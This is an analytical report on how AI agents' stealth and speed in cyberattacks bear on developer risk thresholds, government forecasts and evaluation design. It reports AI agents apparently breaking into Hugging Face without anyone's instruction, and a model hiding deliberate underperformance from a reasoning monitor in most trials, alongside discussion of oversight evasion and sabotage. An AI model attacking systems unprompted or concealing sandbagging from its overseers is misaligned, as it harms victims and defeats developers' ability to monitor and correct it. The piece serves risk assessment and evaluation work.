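Whether default behaviour or capability matters depends on the attacker. The speed view is about operators who attack thousands of organisations and don't much care who notices, so default behaviour is a fair guide to what their agents would do. Default behaviour is also the relevant measure for accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to carry out. The stealth view is about states that want to stay in one ministry's network for a year. They can afford experts who would tell the agents to be stealthy, test the results and try again, so the risk from states has to be judged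 by what the agents are capable of.

Among these tests, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides the best evidence on capability for stealth. Its attacker stayed noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which suggests that telling a model to be stealthy isn't enough. But this result comes from one model, released in February 2026, that was given only instructions. The paper leaves open whether prompting alone could ever produce realistic stealth, and an attacker with time and money could go beyond prompting.

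*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that larger token budgets substantially raised success rates on several kinds of task, including cybersecurity, and that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. A low score at a small budget may therefore reflect the test's token limit more than the model's ability. There is no obvious reason why stealth scores would be different, although nobody has shown that a larger budget makes an agent harder to detect.

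A test of capability would need a real monitoring system and an agent that loses points when it triggers alerts. Running the test with and without a request for stealth, and with and without a defender, gives four conditions. The success rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| | Nobody watching | Active defender |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not asked to be quiet | 60% | 10% |
| Agent asked to be quiet | 50% | 40% |

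In this example, the defender lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points for an agent left to its defaults, but by only 10 for an agent trying to be quiet. An evaluator who ran only the first row would conclude that ordinary monitoring stops most attacks, which would be true only if the attackers were careless. If the second row were instead 50% and 10%, asking the agent to be quiet would have achieved nothing, and the defender's advantage would look much more secure, at least until a better model arrived.

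Such tests can be cheap. Computing for the agents and judges in StealthBench cost about $345 for all 771 runs. A range with working monitoring and a live defender takes far more effort to build, but anyone could repeat the existing tasks with one extra sentence in the prompt.

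## How governments and AI developers weigh stealth

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or delay a model. A model can meet OpenAI's or Google's cyber threshold without being able to avoid detection by its victims, and Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. These frameworks and government assessments record expert judgement about the threat, but they don't measure how often easily detected attacks succeed.

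### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is "Critical" if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

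Whether these levels imply stealth depends on what "hardened" means, which OpenAI doesn't define in the thresholds. If it means only that the defender has removed ways in, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent that gets through qualifies even if it is easy to detect. If a hardened target also has people watching it, the agent would have to avoid detection or finish before they could stop it.

OpenAI has mentioned stealth once when explaining the High level, in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which describes models that could assist with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". But a model can also reach High by writing exploits against well-defended systems, so it can get there without stealth. A model that only assists could also leave the hiding to a person. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI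 was also concerned about models running for longer on their own, which could make it easier to carry out brute-force attacks, which tend to be noisy.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines its cyber threshold by harm. A model reaches the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model that enables enough damage could therefore qualify even if the attacks are easy to detect, and stealth alone might not be enough.

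Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, which may explain the omission. It addresses legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so the policy doesn't fully describe how the company handles cyber risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk report, argues that cyber capabilities drove more of the report's changes than anything else, even though the report has no chapter on them.

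| Developer and level | Operative words | Is stealth required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "reasonably hardened targets" | No, at most implied |
| OpenAI, Critical | "hardened targets" | No, implied if "hardened" includes active monitoring |
| Google | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Absent |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its main policy | Absent |

Google and Anthropic do pay attention to another kind of hiding, in which an AI system deceives its own developer. Google tracks a capability it calls stealth, which it defines as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". Anthropic considers whether a model could commit sabotage unnoticed. These abilities may overlap with the ability to hide from a victim, but an AI system could have one without the other. For example, an agent could write innocent-looking reasoning for its developer while causing thousands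 of failed logins on a victim's network.

### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become the first model to reach Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives the evidence in more detail. The main results appear below, including those from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models.

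| Test | Astra's result | Did the published score depend on detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 100% | No |
| Breaking 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 broken, against 1 for Sol | No |
| Attacking a widely used browser | Working exploit against the official release after 41 hours | No |
| Attacking a hardened operating system | Full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours | No |
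| Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 solved, against 34 for Sol | Not stated |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 solved at least once, 59% average success | Not stated |
| Irregular's smaller challenges | 100% in vulnerability research, 100% in network attacks, 52% in evasion | Yes, for evasion |

The attacks on the browser and the operating system are the strongest evidence. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions, and it could use up to 64 subagents. Its first browser exploit took 29 hours and worked only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. The perfect score on known flaws is weaker evidence. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, because on one task it failed with the assigned flaw and then succeeded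 by recalling a different one.

So detectability appears to have played almost no part in the designation. The 52% for evasion is the only published cyber result directly related to detectability, and OpenAI doesn't say that it influenced the decision. The card also doesn't describe what the evasion challenges required, so the figure can't be read as the share of attacks that a real defender would miss. It does suggest that Astra found evasion harder than the other two skills in that set.

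Leaving detection out makes sense for the part of the threshold that covers writing exploits. An attacker can look for flaws in a copy of a browser on their own computers, where the eventual victim can't detect the work. Stealth matters only when the exploit is used, and a careful human operator could do that instead of a noisy model. The omission matters more for the part of the threshold that covers whole attacks. An agent with an excellent exploit might still lose its access an hour later because defenders noticed it scanning every machine in the building.

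OpenAI doesn't say which part Astra met, but its summary describes finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which corresponds to the first. The published evidence is also strongest for that part. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware. These results needn't contradict OpenAI's own, because the targets and the time allowed may have differed. But given these results, "Critical" doesn't imply that a model can defeat any well-defended organisation.

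OpenAI studied how well Astra could hide its behavior from OpenAI. When testers told the model to underperform on a quiz and conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it in less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. This matters because the AI provider can act as a second defender, and an attacker might instruct a rented model to disguise its purpose from the provider. The result is weak evidence of how well Astra could hide from a victim, who can't see the model's reasoning.

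### Finding the costly stages of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to decide which AI skills to test. They drew on more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven typical kinds of attack, then divided each into stages, from studying the victim to achieving the goal. They looked for the stages that normally take attackers the most time, skill or money, because reducing those demands would help attackers most.

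Suppose a spy needs 100 hours to find a way into a network, 10 to write malware and 200 to stay hidden while reading email. An AI model that writes the malware instantly saves only 10 of the 310 hours, so it hardly changes what the spy can do. A model that halves the work of staying hidden saves 100 hours. An evaluator who tested only malware writing would therefore overrate the first model and miss the greater danger from the second.

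The researchers singled out evasion and persistence (keeping access over time) as areas that existing evaluations often overlooked and where AI could be particularly useful to attackers. They gave stealth more weight than it has in Google's own threshold. They also judged that the models of early 2025 were unlikely on their own to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but this was before the agents behind the attacks of 2026 existed.

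The same method can also support the speed view, because the stages that take the most effort differ between attacks. A ransomware crew that expects to finish over a weekend may put almost no effort into hiding, so a model that makes hiding easier helps it very little. Bottlenecks also shift as AI speeds up particular stages. If AI cut the spy's first two stages to an hour each, hiding would account for 200 of the remaining 202 hours. Stealth may therefore become more important to test for espionage as models get better at breaking in.

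The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, similarly advises companies to write detailed scenarios naming the attacker and the stages of the attack, then look for bottlenecks where AI would help.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

The phrase "state-level attacker" is vague. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, offers a more precise scale. It divides operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC), based on the people, time and money that go into one operation and any infrastructure or access the attacker already has.

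| Level | Typical attacker | Rough effort for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal group or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
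| OC5 | Leading state agency on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stealth isn't a separate criterion in these levels. More capable groups can usually achieve it because they have the resources to study a victim for months and employ specialists in staying hidden. But an AI can have some of the skills normally found together in a human team and lack others. Astra can find flaws that would occupy skilled specialists, but its ability to stay hidden inside a defended network is largely unknown. Assigning it a single OC level would conceal that difference.

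The scale also describes one operation against one target, which suits its purpose of protecting an AI company's model files from theft. An agent that attacks 10,000 small firms at the level of a professional opportunist is still rated OC2, although the combined damage could exceed that of many OC4 operations. The scale therefore fits the harms emphasised by the stealth view much better than those emphasised by the speed view.

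Google uses RAND's work to decide how securely to guard its models. For models that reach its cyber threshold, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It accepts that states might want such a model, but thinks automated defence and society's ability to adapt make the cost of stronger protection hard to justify.

### What governments expect

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made its main forecast in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The forecast uses the British government's standard probability terms, each of which corresponds to a range of probabilities.

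| Judgement for the period to 2027 | NCSC's term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace with AI threats and a large share that don't | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to help with evasion and scale | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
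| Attackers develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

The assessment supports part of each view. The divide between systems means that many poorly defended targets will remain, which the speed view depends on. But the NCSC also expected skilled attackers to use AI to hide, for example by changing their malware and infrastructure quickly. Its later remark that AI attacks were relatively easy to detect doesn't contradict this, because an agent running on its default behavior can be easy to detect even if an expert can use the same model to make a human operation harder to detect.

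"Unlikely" here still means about a one in three chance. The NCSC added that skilled people would need to stay involved in advanced attacks, but nobody directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. It is debatable whether that break-in was "advanced" in the NCSC's sense, but the forecast no longer looks cautious. The part of the forecast about evasion is harder to check because the best examples would be attacks nobody has noticed.

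The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, was more cautious. It concluded that attackers were already using AI, but that it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. When it came out in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, it said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Even if the overall balance is uncertain, attackers could still have a clear advantage against organisations that have no one to run the new defensive tools.

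NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) leans toward the view that speed matters more than stealth, warning that attackers can exploit newly found flaws faster and at greater scale. But it also advises checking that organisations can detect and contain intruders, which would be of little use if fast attacks always finished before defenders could respond.

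The clearest case for the speed view comes from Meserole (2026), head of the Frontier Model Forum. In *The AI Security Landscape*, he told a US House subcommittee that AI would probably have an especially large effect on small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may have ignored such targets because they weren't worth the effort, and automation reduces that effort. This is the speed view's economic argument, although he didn't claim that noise is harmless. He also asked for evaluations to cover persistence, which is closer to the stealth view. His organisation depends on the AI industry for support, but his warning that its members' products endanger water utilities reflects poorly on them.

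Maschmeyer comes closest to fully defending the stealth view, since he holds that attacks usually fail once discovered. Rodriguez and colleagues are also interested in hiding, but they make a narrower claim about what evaluators have neglected. None of these authors or agencies argues that stealth is irrelevant or that only stealthy attacks are dangerous.

### Whether a threshold should require stealth

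A developer that made stealth a condition of its threshold could miss a model that causes enormous harm to weak targets. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare needed only nine days, and an AI agent might need much less time. One argument for the condition is that society can adapt to noisy attacks, because victims recognise them and warn others, and defenders improve their tools, as Google expects. This argument is strong for banks and technology companies but weak for the organisations Meserole worries about, since the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI defences by 2027.

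A better reply is that a few noisy break-ins wouldn't do enough damage to belong in OpenAI's framework, which reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion in 2024, so it would take more than 30 attacks of that size to reach even $100 billion. But AI could make dozens of simultaneous attacks practical, so a developer has to add up the damage from a whole campaign. OpenAI says it now assesses cyber risk at the level of campaigns as well as single operations.

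A developer that ignores stealth might overestimate a model's risk, putting one that is easily detected in the same category as a state's best hackers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and expects its safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work. If a model could break into defended networks but never stay there, some of that caution would be unnecessary, and defenders would have gone without a useful tool for a while.

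The best reply is that a state can supply the stealth a model lacks, as GTG-1002 apparently did when it handed its access to other teams. This justifies strict limits on who can use a model that is good at breaking in, even if its attacks are easy to detect, but not the assumption that an unskilled criminal with the same model could spy on a defence ministry for a year.

Separate thresholds for mass harm and high-consequence operations would work better than a single one. For mass harm, an evaluator would measure how often a model succeeds against ordinary, thinly monitored networks, what each success costs and how many attacks can run at once. Detectable activity would count against the model only if it made attacks fail. For high-consequence operations, the evaluator would use a well-monitored target with an active defender, and count a success only if the agent reached its objective before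 the defender contained it. For long-term spying, the agent would also have to keep its access.

Suppose a noisy model succeeds in 60% of attacks on ordinary networks and 5% on defended ones, while a quieter but less capable model succeeds in 30% and 25%. The noisy model would rank as more dangerous in a test on ordinary networks alone, but less dangerous in a test on defended networks alone. Now suppose the developer runs both tests, with a threshold of 50% on ordinary networks for mass harm and 20% on defended networks for high-consequence operations. The noisy model crosses only the first threshold and the quieter model only the second, so the developer can see which danger to address in each.

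OpenAI's High and Critical levels already do some of this, because High covers greater volumes of familiar attacks while Critical covers novel attacks on harder targets. But the levels form a single scale with High below Critical, so a model that could harm thousands of weak organisations would normally be subject only to High's weaker safeguards, however large the total damage.

Separate thresholds have their own weakness, because a model can easily score lower on stealth than it is capable of. The score may reflect only the model's default behavior, as with StealthBench, or deliberate underperformance, which Astra's results show a developer might not catch. Evaluators would need to ask the model for stealth, give it an experienced operator and repeat the test as tools improve. Even then, a low stealth score should never exempt a model from the threshold for mass harm.
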